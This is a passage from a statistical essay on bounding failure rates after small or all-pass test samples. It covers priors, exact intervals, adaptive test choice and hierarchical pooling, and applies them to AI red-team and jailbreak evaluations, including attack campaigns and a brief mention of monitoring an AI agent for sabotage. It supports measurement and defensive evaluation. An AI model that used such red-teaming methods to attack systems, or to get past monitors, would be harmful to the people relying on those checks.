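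The engineers' earlier simulations had shown little sign of this problem. They compared the Jeffreys prior with bootstrapped maximum likelihood on samples of 15 to 100 tests, using 200 random samples of each size. The Jeffreys prior gave smaller errors in small samples, and they saw no degenerate curves in the posterior draws they plotted, although they noted that such curves were possible in theory.

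The way they computed the prior may have helped hide the problem. They tabulated it for values of β from 0.001 to 2 and interpolated between them. The integral of 1/β from 0.001 to 1 is only 6.9, so the total is finite for a program that stays within the table. Even without a table, a sampling program can print plausible numbers for an improper posterior, because it samples only part of the range.

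### Fixed and random designs

The Jeffreys prior fails in the earthquake model because of how the engineers calculate the information, not because of the normal curve. In ordinary regressions, the Jeffreys penalty gives finite estimates for separated samples with both the logit model and the probit model, which also uses the normal curve.

In an ordinary regression, the analyst treats the tested predictor values as fixed and adds up the information from those trials. In the earthquake model, the engineers treat the intensity as random and average the information over its possible values. The next table shows the results of both calculations for a logistic regression with six trials and a predicted failure rate of 50% at an attack effort of 3.5. The fixed design has one trial at each whole-number effort from 1 to 6, while in the random design testers draw each effort from a uniform distribution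 between 0.5 and 6.5. Each entry is the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, which is the Jeffreys prior before rescaling.

| Slope | Fixed design | Random design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.0066 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.00018 |

At a slope of 1, the two designs give nearly the same value. At a slope of 100, the curve is almost a step, and none of the six fixed efforts is close enough to the step to have an uncertain outcome. The information from the fixed design therefore falls exponentially as the slope increases. In the random design, the testers could always have drawn an effort close to the step, and the chance of drawing one shrinks only in proportion to 1/slope.

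The random column falls like 1/slope², which would give a finite total if only the slope varied. But the intercept varies too, and the range of intercepts that keep the 50% point between 3 and 4 grows in proportion to the slope. The total weight at each slope therefore falls only like 1/slope, and adding it up over all slopes gives infinity. The same argument holds if the normal curve replaces the logistic one.

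Chen, Ibrahim and Kim show that, for fixed designs in a class of models for pass/fail data, the Jeffreys prior has lighter tails than a t distribution and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its tails are light enough that the prior has a finite integral.

A red team that sets its levels of effort in advance can use the fixed calculation and avoid the improper posterior, but the prior then depends on which tests the team runs and changes whenever it adds a level. The posterior is also proper for a single failure rate with no predictor, for example after 20 passes under a Beta(½, ½) prior.

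### A prior with one adjustable number

In 2025, Van Biesbroeck and colleagues kept the random design and changed the prior. They look for the prior that maximises the expected information among those for which the average of β^ε is finite, where ε is a small positive number. The solution is

π(α, β) ∝ J(α, β) · β^γ,

where J is the Jeffreys prior and γ is ε divided by a constant from the measure of information. Near zero, the new prior behaves like β^(γ−1), which has a finite integral for any γ above zero. For large β it behaves like β^(γ−3), which has a finite integral for any γ below 2. They therefore allow values of γ between 0 and 2.

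The upper limit on γ should be 1. Their calculation holds α fixed, but a proper posterior requires a finite integral over both parameters. When β is very large, the curve is so flat that a huge range of medians fit the data about equally well, and the width of that range in log α grows in proportion to β. This contributes another factor of β, so the tail behaves like β^(γ−2) and its integral is finite only if γ is below 1. The value of 0.5 in their main illustration meets this condition, but five of the values in their experiments, from 1.1 to 1.9, do not.

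The adjusted prior loses some of the objectivity that motivated the reference prior, because the analyst has to choose γ. A value close to zero keeps the prior close to Jeffreys but leaves the posterior close to improper, so the analyst has to compromise, much as when choosing the strength of a penalty. The form of the adjustment also depends on how information is measured. Van Biesbroeck uses a different family of divergences from Bernardo's. With Bernardo's measure, the constraint would enter through an exponential and change the prior's tails more drastically.

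A proper posterior does not guarantee a sensible curve. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues acknowledge that their prior can still produce step-like estimates after a degenerate sample. Near zero, the prior weight below β is proportional to β^γ. If this held exactly up to β = 1, the share of the weight below 1 that lies below 0.01 would be 10% for γ = 0.5 and 63% for γ = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the curve is already almost a step, and a degenerate sample contains no evidence against such a curve.

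Only a prior that strongly disfavors small β would rule out step-shaped curves for certain. The engineers decided against one because some curves really are steep. If the intensity measure predicts failure almost perfectly, the true β is close to zero, and such a prior would stop them from learning this.

### Choosing the next test

A better remedy is to collect data that are not degenerate. The engineers extend the reasoning behind the reference prior from the choice of prior to the choice of test:

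1. Start with two tests and calculate the posterior.
2. For each available intensity, predict the probability of failure and of survival.
3. Calculate how far each outcome would move the posterior, and average the two according to their probabilities.
4. Run the test with the highest average, update the posterior and repeat.

After a series of survivals under weak shaking, another weak test would almost certainly end in survival too and change the posterior little, so the procedure moves to stronger shaking. The main practical reason for the constrained prior is that the procedure needs a proper posterior at every step, including after the first few tests, when degenerate samples are most common.

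In simulations where the probit model was exactly right, the chosen tests clustered near two intensities, α·e^(−β) and α·e^β, where the failure probabilities are 16% and 84%. This makes sense because two well-measured points are enough to determine a two-parameter curve, and tests at much lower or higher intensities have nearly certain outcomes.

### Results for a nuclear plant's pipes

Van Biesbroeck and colleagues tried the method on a computer model of pipework from a French pressurised water reactor, which engineers had checked against shaking-table experiments. They generated artificial earthquakes based on 97 real recordings and ran 80,000 simulations. A pipe failed if one of its elbows rotated by more than 3.8 degrees, which happened in 10% of the simulations. At that rate, a set of 20 randomly chosen earthquakes would cause no failures 12% of the time.

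They then treated each simulation as a test with a pass/fail result. In the standard method, they drew earthquakes at random and used the Jeffreys prior. In the alternative, they chose each earthquake by the procedure above, with γ from 0.1 to 1.9. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each method, with up to 250 tests each time, and compared the estimates with a reference curve from the full set of simulations.

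In the illustrated example with 20 random tests, the credible intervals were narrow and badly wrong. The sample was degenerate, and the estimated curves were nearly vertical. With 20 chosen tests, the intervals followed the reference curve. With 80 tests, the chosen ones also gave narrower intervals than the random ones.

The number of tests needed to eliminate degenerate samples depended on the measure of intensity. With peak ground acceleration, the strongest acceleration of the ground, choosing the tests eliminated them within about 20 tests. With a measure tuned to the pipe's natural frequency, it took up to about 50. The tuned measure predicts failure better, so its true curve is steeper and a small sample is more likely to be perfectly separated. A red team with a very good measure of attack effort should also expect to need more trials before degenerate samples disappear.

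The advantage in accuracy was clearest below 50 tests, and with the tuned measure it lasted throughout. Even after 250 random tests, the standard method's squared bias was almost ten times the error caused by the probit curve's inexact fit. With peak ground acceleration, the advantage became doubtful after about 100 tests, because the probit curve fits poorly at high accelerations, where the procedure places many of its tests.

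These results are better evidence for choosing tests than for the new prior. The standard method and the alternative differ in both test selection and prior, and no experiment combined random tests with the constrained prior. However, when the engineers analysed data from chosen tests with the ordinary Jeffreys prior, the results were about as good. Changing γ also made little difference. Once passes and failures overlap in the sample, the Jeffreys posterior is proper and the constraint is hardly needed.

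The Jeffreys posterior is improper when the sample is degenerate, so the sampling program that produced the narrow intervals from 20 random tests had no valid distribution to sample from. Those intervals show how misleading such output can be, but not what intervals the constrained prior would have given for the same 20 tests.

The engineers suggest deciding when to stop by tracking how much the expected information changes from one test to the next. Their example threshold would have ended testing after about 40 tests with peak ground acceleration and about 60 with the tuned measure. They also advise continuing until the sample is no longer degenerate, even if the threshold is met sooner.

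That advice assumes that some available test is severe enough to cause a failure. In this study, the strongest earthquakes broke the pipe at least about 70% of the time, and in a simpler simulation the procedure still worked well when the strongest test had an 80% chance of causing a failure. If a model withstands a red team's strongest attack, the sample will contain only passes, whatever order the team runs its tests in.

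## The failure rate after a run of identical outcomes

When a model passes every trial of a single test, the failure rate is the only quantity to estimate. After 20 passes, common methods give upper bounds on that rate from 0% to 15%, and the choice of method can raise the number of trials a developer needs by more than half.

### Bounds from 20 passes

The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, rejects a failure rate if a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability below 5%. No result is better than 20 passes, so the upper bound is the rate at which 20 passes have a probability of exactly 5%:

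(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 20 trials it gives 15%, which is slightly too high, but for hundreds of trials it is almost identical to the exact bound.

Wilson's method uses a normal approximation but calculates the standard error from the rate under test instead of the estimate. The bound is the rate that lies 1.645 standard errors above the observed rate of zero:

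p = 1.645 √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives p = 1.645²/(n + 1.645²) = 11.9%.

The ordinary normal approximation, with its standard error of zero, gives a bound of 0%.

A 95% Bayesian upper bound is the failure rate below which 95% of the posterior probability lies. After 20 passes and no failures, a uniform prior gives a posterior probability of (1 − u)²¹ that the rate is above u. Setting this to 0.05 gives a bound of 13.3%, which is the exact bound for 21 passes, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra pass. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior is Beta(½, 20½) and the bound is 9.0%.

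| Method | Upper bound after 0 failures in 20 | Lower bound after 20 failures in 20 | Coverage just beyond the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 100% | About 0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 9.0% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 88.1% | 92.1% |
| Uniform prior | 13.3% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 13.9% | 86.1% | 95.0% |
| Rule of three | 15.0% | 85.0% | 96.1% |

The third column mirrors the second. If a model completes a dangerous task in all 20 attempts, the exact method gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 86.1% on its completion rate. The upper bound is 100% by any method.

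Published bounds can also differ because some are one-sided and others are the upper end of a two-sided interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact method to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between the two ends and would give an upper limit of 16.8% for 20 passes. This is in effect a 97.5% upper bound, because the lower end is zero and cannot be too high. If a report gives only "the exact 95% limit" for 20 passes, the figure could therefore be 13.9% (one-sided) or 16.8% (two-sided).

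### A prior that gives no bound

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both Beta(a, a) distributions, with a = 1 and a = ½ respectively. Analysts who want to assume as little as possible also commonly use Beta(0, 0), whose density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) and is flat on the logit scale. This prior is improper, but the posterior is proper whenever the sample contains both outcomes, and its mean is then the observed share of failures.

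After 20 passes, the posterior density is proportional to

p⁻¹ (1 − p)¹⁹.

Near p = 0 this behaves like 1/p, so the posterior is improper, as in the earthquake model, and gives no upper bound on p. The same thing happens near p = 1 after 20 failures.

Values of a just above zero give a proper posterior but a bound that is far too low. After 20 passes, the bound is 2.9% for a = 0.1 and 0.017% for a = 0.01. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that reducing a can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that an analysis can hardly count as objective when the usual "noninformative" priors disagree this much.

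After a long run of n passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.92/n under the Jeffreys prior and 3/n under the uniform prior, so the Jeffreys bound stays at about 64% of the uniform bound however many more passes follow.

### Coverage near the edge

A 20-trial test gives its lowest upper bound when no trial fails. If the true failure rate is below that bound, the upper bound from every possible sample is above the true rate, so coverage is 100%.

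When the true rate is just above that value, samples with no failures give a bound that is too low. With the Jeffreys prior, this starts at a true rate of 9.0%. A model with that rate passes all 20 trials 15% of the time, so coverage drops from 100% to 85%. Coverage then rises as samples with no failures become less likely, and reaches 95% again at a true rate of 13.9%, which is the exact bound. The last column of the table shows the size of this first drop for each method.

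Coverage is therefore no help in choosing between these methods when failures are very rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, every method in the table except the normal approximation has 100% coverage, including the rule of three, whose bound is 150 times the true rate.

When the true failure rate is low, a two-sided interval can miss it because the interval's lower end is too high. After 20 passes, the usual 95% interval with a uniform prior runs from 0.12% to 16.1%, because it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. If the true rate is 0.1%, no sample of 20 trials gives an interval that contains it. If the true rate is 1%, coverage is only 82%, because a single failure moves the lower end to 1.2%. Wilson's two-sided interval starts at zero after a clean sample, so it can contain a true rate of 0.1%, but its coverage still falls to 84% for true rates just below 0.89%. A red team with an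 all-pass sample should report the one-sided upper bound and leave the lower end at zero.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the normal approximation is unreliable even in large tests. With a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of its 95% interval rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. At 592 trials, the interval from a sample with one failure ends just below 0.5%, so it misses the true rate, as does the interval from a sample with no failures. Textbooks usually advise using the normal interval only if the expected numbers of failures and passes are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can check this condition without knowing the true rate.

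### How many clean trials a developer needs

A developer may have to show that the failure rate is below some threshold before releasing a model. The table gives the number of trials needed if all of them pass.

| Method | Bound of 5% | Bound of 1% | Bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 38 | 191 | 1,920 |
| Wilson | 52 | 268 | 2,703 |
| Uniform prior | 58 | 298 | 2,994 |
| Exact | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
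| Rule of three | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |

Using the Jeffreys prior instead of the exact method reduces the number of consecutive passes required at the 1% threshold from 299 to 191, but it raises the error rate. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 15% chance of passing 191 trials in a row and a 5% chance of passing 299. A regulator who wants to approve at most one in 20 such models has to require 299.

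These numbers also assume a perfect record. One failure raises the exact method's requirement for a 1% bound from 299 trials to 473.

### Uniform or Jeffreys?

The argument for the Jeffreys prior is mostly about average performance. Brown and colleagues compared intervals by their length and by how close their coverage comes to the stated level. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, which they find very similar. They considered the exact interval but did not recommend it. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that practitioners use exact intervals widely, but specialists often call them too conservative because they tend to be wide and to have coverage well above the stated level.

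Brown and colleagues' recommendation concerns two-sided intervals, where an error at one end can offset an error at the other. They note that one-sided intervals behave differently because the skewness of the binomial distribution matters more. A red team that needs an upper bound after an all-pass sample needs a one-sided interval, and here Wilson and Jeffreys are no longer similar. Wilson gives a bound of 11.9% and Jeffreys gives 9.0%.

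On the other side, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) focused on the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. "Bayes-Laplace" is another name for the uniform prior, which they supported over the other noninformative priors a year later in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) extends the dispute to outcomes with more than two categories. Tuyl argues that two proposed objective priors are inadequate when a category has a count of zero, and that the uniform prior, which Jeffreys had proposed for that model, needs no replacement.

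The main objection to the Jeffreys prior is that its density is infinite at a failure rate of zero. The likelihood for an all-pass sample also peaks there, so the prior adds weight to the most extreme interpretation of the sample, that the model never fails. Before any trials, the Jeffreys prior gives a 6% chance that the failure rate is below 1%, and the uniform prior gives 1%. After 20 passes, the chances are 48% and 19%. A developer could use the 48% to say that the model is about as likely as not to fail less than once in a hundred trials, but the gap between the two figures comes from the choice of prior.

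The uniform prior is safer than the Jeffreys prior for an upper bound, because its upper bound is almost the same as the exact one and carries nearly the same guarantee. But it gives a poor point estimate. Its posterior mean after 20 passes is 1/22, or 4.5%, about twice the Jeffreys figure. It also worsens the reversed rankings caused by unequal sample sizes. The estimated failure rate for a version with no failures in 20 trials would be 11 times that of a version with 3 failures in 1,000, compared with seven times under the Jeffreys prior.

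The reversal disappears if every model has the same number of trials. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose scoring AI models by their posterior means under a uniform prior, and prove that this ranks them in the same order as their average scores, so two models that each pass all 20 trials remain tied.

### The case for an informative prior

Winkler and colleagues reject both sides of this dispute because any symmetric prior gives a 50% chance that the failure rate is above one half, which nobody would believe about, say, a new medical product. They would rather have analysts state what they know.

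Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. They instead choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%, which gives a posterior mean of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%.

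The low bound depends on the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one. The prior alone gave a bound of 0.75% before anyone had tried the new agent, and 167 clean trials could not have established a bound that low on their own. Developers may find the assumption reasonable for a small model update, but it would be hard to defend to an outside tester who suspects that the update introduced a new weakness.

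Winkler and colleagues also warn that using a cautious upper bound on an error rate can lead to a risky decision. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate is the rule-of-three bound, 3/13,000, the chance that the baby has the disorder is about 1.7% (the paper gives 1.8%). If it is the mean of an informed posterior, 1/14,000, the chance is 5.3%. The upper bound therefore makes the disorder seem about a third as likely. Similarly, if a monitor for sabotage by an AI agent has no false alarms on record, using the upper bound on its false-alarm rate makes a real alarm easier to dismiss.

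### Simulations of AI tests

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior for small AI evaluations. In their main simulation, the usual 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage at 100 trials, while both alternatives came close to the stated coverage at every sample size from 3 to 100. The usual intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

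Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior their Bayesian method assumes. When the true rates come from the prior, 95% credible intervals contain them 95% of the time on average, by the definition of a posterior. The simulation therefore could not have shown poor average coverage for the uniform prior. It is more informative about Wilson's interval, which has no such guarantee.

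The simulation also includes few low failure rates. A uniform distribution puts only 5% of true rates below 5% and 1% below 1%, so about one of the 100 simulated rates would be as low as most developers hope theirs is. If the method did badly at such rates, the average would barely change.

Bowyer and colleagues did test cases where the prior is wrong. They drew true accuracies from three narrower distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%, and also fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%. With the narrower distributions, the uniform prior gave intervals that were too wide, but this improved quickly with more data. If a wrong answer counts as a failure, the lowest fixed failure rate was 5%. They did not separately test rates below 5%, where the two-sided interval with a uniform prior has the problems described above.

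Arawjo tested lower rates in September 2026 to choose default methods for evalstats, a package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations covered pass rates from 2% to 98% and sample sizes of up to 100 trials, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination. The table shows the results for 95% intervals on a single pass rate.

| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
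| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

The Jeffreys and Wilson intervals scored best on a measure that combines width with the size of any misses. Jeffreys was slightly ahead, but evalstats uses Wilson because Arawjo prefers a frequentist method for consistency. Wilson is a sensible default for reporting a benchmark score, where coverage only needs to be right on average. For a release threshold, the lowest coverage matters more, and only the exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%. Certifying a 1% failure rate takes only 31 more clean trials with the exact method than with Wilson's.

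The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude AISI's ten attempts per cyber range and Irregular's seven Elite challenges. Arawjo describes the cutoff as loosely based on the simulations, and justifies it by saying that false positives are hard to control in very small samples and that corrections for AI judges perform poorly with few human labels. Neither reason applies to an exact bound on one rate, which is valid for any number of independent trials. Ten passes in ten trials give an upper bound of 25.9% on the failure rate, and seven in seven give 34.8%. These bounds are weak, but publishing them is better than leaving readers to guess how high the failure rate could be.

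### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a clean result favours one plausible failure rate over another, which an upper bound does not show. The ratio divides the probability of the result at one rate by its probability at the other. The table compares pairs of rates where one is half the other, and each entry shows how many times more probable a clean result is at the lower rate.

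| Rates compared | 20 passes | 520 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 2.9 | Over a trillion |
| 0.5% and 1% | 1.1 | 14 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.3 |
| 0.005% and 0.01% | 1.001 | 1.03 |

The second column of results is for a benchmark the size of AdvBench. A run with no failures on its 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one failure in 174. It is strong evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%, but it barely distinguishes one failure in 2,000 from one in 1,000.

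Kaur uses the same calculation to compare a clean result with a single failure. Suppose we run 20 trials to distinguish a given failure rate from half that rate. If the higher rate is above about 3.5%, a clean result is stronger evidence for the lower rate than one failure would be for the higher rate. Below that, the single failure is stronger evidence. With 520 trials, the crossover is at 0.13%. Clean results are therefore worth citing for common failures, where a bad model would probably have failed at least once.

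The evidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer starts out thinking the higher and lower failure rates equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a likelihood ratio of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1% then takes 915 clean trials, and distinguishing 0.005% from 0.01% takes 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

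Better attacks can reduce these numbers. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is then nine times as probable for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one, so it provides more evidence than thousands of prompts that rarely work. If the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, the ratio is only 1.5. To tell which case applies, the red team has to try the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur finds that laboratories rarely report even the success rate against unsafe models.

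### Does Firth's remedy carry over?

The success of Firth's method in regression suggests an argument for using it here. The argument is that an all-pass sample is a case of separation, and Firth's penalty makes the estimate finite under separation, so Firth's method gives a better estimate of the failure rate.

Firth's penalty makes the logit finite, but the estimated failure rate was already finite, at 0%. Changing that estimate to 2.4% does not reduce the uncertainty about the true rate. Getting a finite logit is also no reason to choose 2.4% in particular, because a penalty of any positive strength gives a finite logit.

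A better estimate has to be closer to the true failure rate or lead to better decisions. The next table compares the typical error of the observed share of failures with that of Firth's estimate, over all possible results of a 20-trial test. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the true rate, in percentage points.

| True failure rate | Observed share | Firth's estimate |
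|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 8.9 | 8.6 |

Firth's estimate is more accurate than the maximum likelihood estimate only if the true failure rate is between about 9% and 91%, so it is less accurate when failures are rare. For example, if the true rate is 0.1%, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. After 20 passes in 20 trials, maximum likelihood predicts no failures in a million uses, while Firth's method predicts about 24,000.

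Forecasts can also reasonably be judged by the logarithmic score instead of squared error. This score penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of zero therefore gets an infinite penalty the first time the model fails, so every positive estimate scores better. A developer deciding whether to buy insurance or build a safeguard should likewise never use zero. This is a good argument against the maximum likelihood estimate, but it gives no reason to prefer 2.4% to 0.5%.

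Reducing bias, the purpose of the penalty in regression, is no reason to use it here either, because the observed share is already unbiased.

Exact intervals from regression also apply here and require no penalty or prior. For 20 passes in 20 trials, the one-sided 95% interval for the logit of the failure rate runs from minus infinity to −1.82, which matches the exact upper bound of 13.9% on the rate.

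## Adding information from other groups of trials, graded attacks and token probabilities

After twenty passes in twenty trials, the failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 14%. A red team can narrow that range without running thousands more trials if it can use results from related tests, vary the strength of its attacks or read the model's token probabilities. Most of these methods need an extra assumption, and a sample with no failures usually contains too little information to test it.

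### A Firth regression on eight language models

Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, used Firth's penalty to study how eight language models respond to users who mention mental distress. They wrote 840 prompts covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four severity levels (level 0 describes no symptom) and in five phrasings. A separate model judged whether each reply referred the user to a mental health professional, another healthcare professional or a helpline, so the study counts referrals rather than failures.

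For each model, the regression has an intercept, three coefficients that compare each severity level with the one below, and 41 coefficients for symptoms. If a model makes no referrals at level 0 and some at level 1, maximum likelihood gives an infinite coefficient for that step. Benson and colleagues therefore use Firth's method, with likelihood-ratio tests and profile intervals.

All eight models made significantly more referrals at level 1 than at level 0. Further increases in severity had a significant effect for only some models. Every model made some referrals at level 0, so the level 1 result does not come from separation between the two levels. Separation is more likely when analysing a single type of referral, since four of the models rarely mentioned helplines.

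Benson and colleagues plot their odds ratios but do not identify the separated cases. A made-up example can still show what the penalty would contribute. Each severity level has 210 prompts. Suppose a model gives no helpline referrals at level 0 and ten at level 1, and we leave symptoms out of the analysis.

| Method | Odds ratio, level 1 to level 0 | 95% profile interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Infinite | 4.9 to infinity |
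| Firth | 22 | 2.8 to about 2,800 |

Both intervals exclude 1, so the conclusion that the model responds to symptoms doesn't depend on the penalty, but the estimate of 22 and the upper limit of 2,800 do. Using equal numbers of prompts at each level avoids the reversed rankings that unequal samples can cause.

The symptom coefficients are a bigger concern. Each symptom has only 20 prompts, and a model that rarely mentions helplines will give no helpline referrals for many symptoms. Firth's method adds half a referral and half a non-referral per coefficient, so with 45 coefficients it adds 22.5 of each. If a model gave only a dozen referrals in 840 replies, the artificial referrals would outnumber the real ones.

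*BiasTrace* (2026), which used features of a model's reasoning to predict biased answers, instead handled separation by dropping one feature from its main analysis. That feature, whether the model acknowledged the bias, predicted the outcome almost perfectly in part of the data. Dropping it barely changed the other coefficients (the one for overthinking stayed near 2.06), so the conclusions about them look safe. But the main analysis can't estimate the effect of acknowledging bias, which may be the strongest predictor in the data.

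### Borrowing from earlier versions

If the red team has tested many earlier versions of its model, it can use those results through partial pooling, in which each version has its own failure rate and the rates come from a common distribution. This is a compromise between ignoring the earlier results and treating all versions as having the same failure rate.

The beta-binomial model uses a Beta(a, b) distribution for the rates. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means that the versions differ less. After k failures in n trials, the posterior mean for the new version is

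(a + k)/(a + b + n).

Earlier versions might suggest a Beta(1, 49) prior, which has a mean failure rate of 2% and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. After 0 failures in 20 trials of the new version, the posterior is Beta(1, 69), with a mean of 1/70, or 1.4%. This is a weighted average of the prior mean, 2%, and the new version's observed rate, 0%, with weights of 50/70 and 20/70.

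The upper bound is 4.2%, compared with 13.9% for the exact method. Most of that improvement comes from the earlier versions, since the prior gives an upper bound of 5.9% even without the 20 new trials.

The answer depends on how much the earlier rates vary between versions as well as on their mean. The priors below all have a mean of 2% but assume different amounts of variation. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the formula for the second column, B(a, b + n)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function.

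| Prior | Chance that all 20 trials pass | Posterior mean after 20 passes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 4.9) | 84% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Beta(1, 49) | 71% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Beta(10, 490) | 67% | 1.9% | 3.0% |

In the first row, most versions almost never fail and a few fail often, so 20 passes are good evidence that the new version is one of the safe ones. In the last row, all versions have similar rates, so 20 more trials change the estimate little.

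Engineers often borrow information in this way. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) reports that combining results from similar equipment often gives more accurate posteriors than using a noninformative prior. It adds that even a few observed failures make the conclusions much less sensitive to the prior.

### When every group is clean

The spread of failures across earlier groups shows how much the groups' failure rates differ. Suppose ten versions had 20 trials each, with four failures in total. If all versions had the same failure rate, the chance of all four coming from a single version would be about 1 in 1,300, so that result would be strong evidence that the rates differ. One failure in each of four versions would not be.

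With no failures, the data can't show how much the versions' failure rates differ. If the ten versions share one failure rate, their 200 passes give an exact upper bound of 1.5%. If they are unrelated, only the new version's own 20 passes count, and its bound is 13.9%. Both assumptions fit the data almost perfectly, provided the failure rates are low enough, so the choice between the two bounds depends on the analyst's prior for how much versions differ.

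Estimating the Beta distribution from the data doesn't solve this. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes two ways to fit it to repeated attacks on many queries. The two-stage method calculates the observed failure rate for each query and fits a Beta distribution to those rates. Its equations contain the logarithm of each rate, which is undefined at zero, so the method can't be used if even one query has no failures.

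The one-stage method fits the beta-binomial likelihood directly and can handle some queries without failures. But if none of K queries produces a failure in n attempts, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a is

−K [1/(a + b) + 1/(a + b + 1) + … + 1/(a + b + n − 1)].

This is always negative, so the likelihood keeps rising as *a* falls towards zero. The estimated average failure rate also falls to zero, as it did for a single all-pass sample. Testing more queries only makes the slope steeper.

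### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Hierarchical models, which include the beta-binomial, are now fairly common in AI evaluation. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* fits a hierarchical model to 20,812 attacks, with separate intercepts for risk domains, instruction templates and target models. The intercepts in each set come from a common distribution, so a target model that never fails can still have a finite estimate if other target models fail.

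Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present AISI's framework for this, *HiBayES*. They recommend hierarchical Bayesian models partly because these models remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The accompanying software, which has the same name, analyses logs from Inspect, AISI's testing tool.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in two domains, coding and reasoning. On the logit scale, each domain's accuracy comes from a normal distribution. The main part of that distribution's mean has a Normal(0, 1) prior. Its standard deviation has a HalfNormal(0.1) prior (the positive half of a normal curve with standard deviation 0.1), which assumes that domains differ very little. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 on the logit scale.

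The 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers easily overrode the prior, but 20 trials could not. A red team that used the same priors for its failure rate would start with only about a 0.5% probability that the rate was below 5%. After 20 passes, its posterior mean would be about 9%, twice the estimate from a uniform prior. Luettgau and colleagues advise analysts to check what a prior implies before fitting the model, and to use experience with models from the same family or developer. A red team should follow that advice instead of copying the example's priors.

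Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky for small tests. It applies when one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model fails 3 of 1,000 trials and another passes all 20 of its trials. With uniform priors, the first model's narrow interval lies inside the second's, which runs from 0% to 13.3%. The two models would count as equivalent, although the second could easily fail ten times as often.

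The measured benefits of partial pooling are modest so far. *HSPR* (2026), which predicts the scores of software agents from a subset of benchmark tasks, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points with its hierarchy and 1.81 without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.30, so the hierarchy may not have helped. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used cross-validation to compare models that pooled five laboratory tasks with models that treated them separately, and selected a pooled model. Neither study tested pooling on a set of groups with no failures.

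### How far to trust the earlier versions

Hariri and colleagues allow evaluators to reuse earlier evidence when they can justify it, but leave open how to do so. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) addresses a similar problem in laboratory studies. Its model multiplies the historical mean by a factor δ, so the current group's expected rate can be higher or lower than the historical mean.

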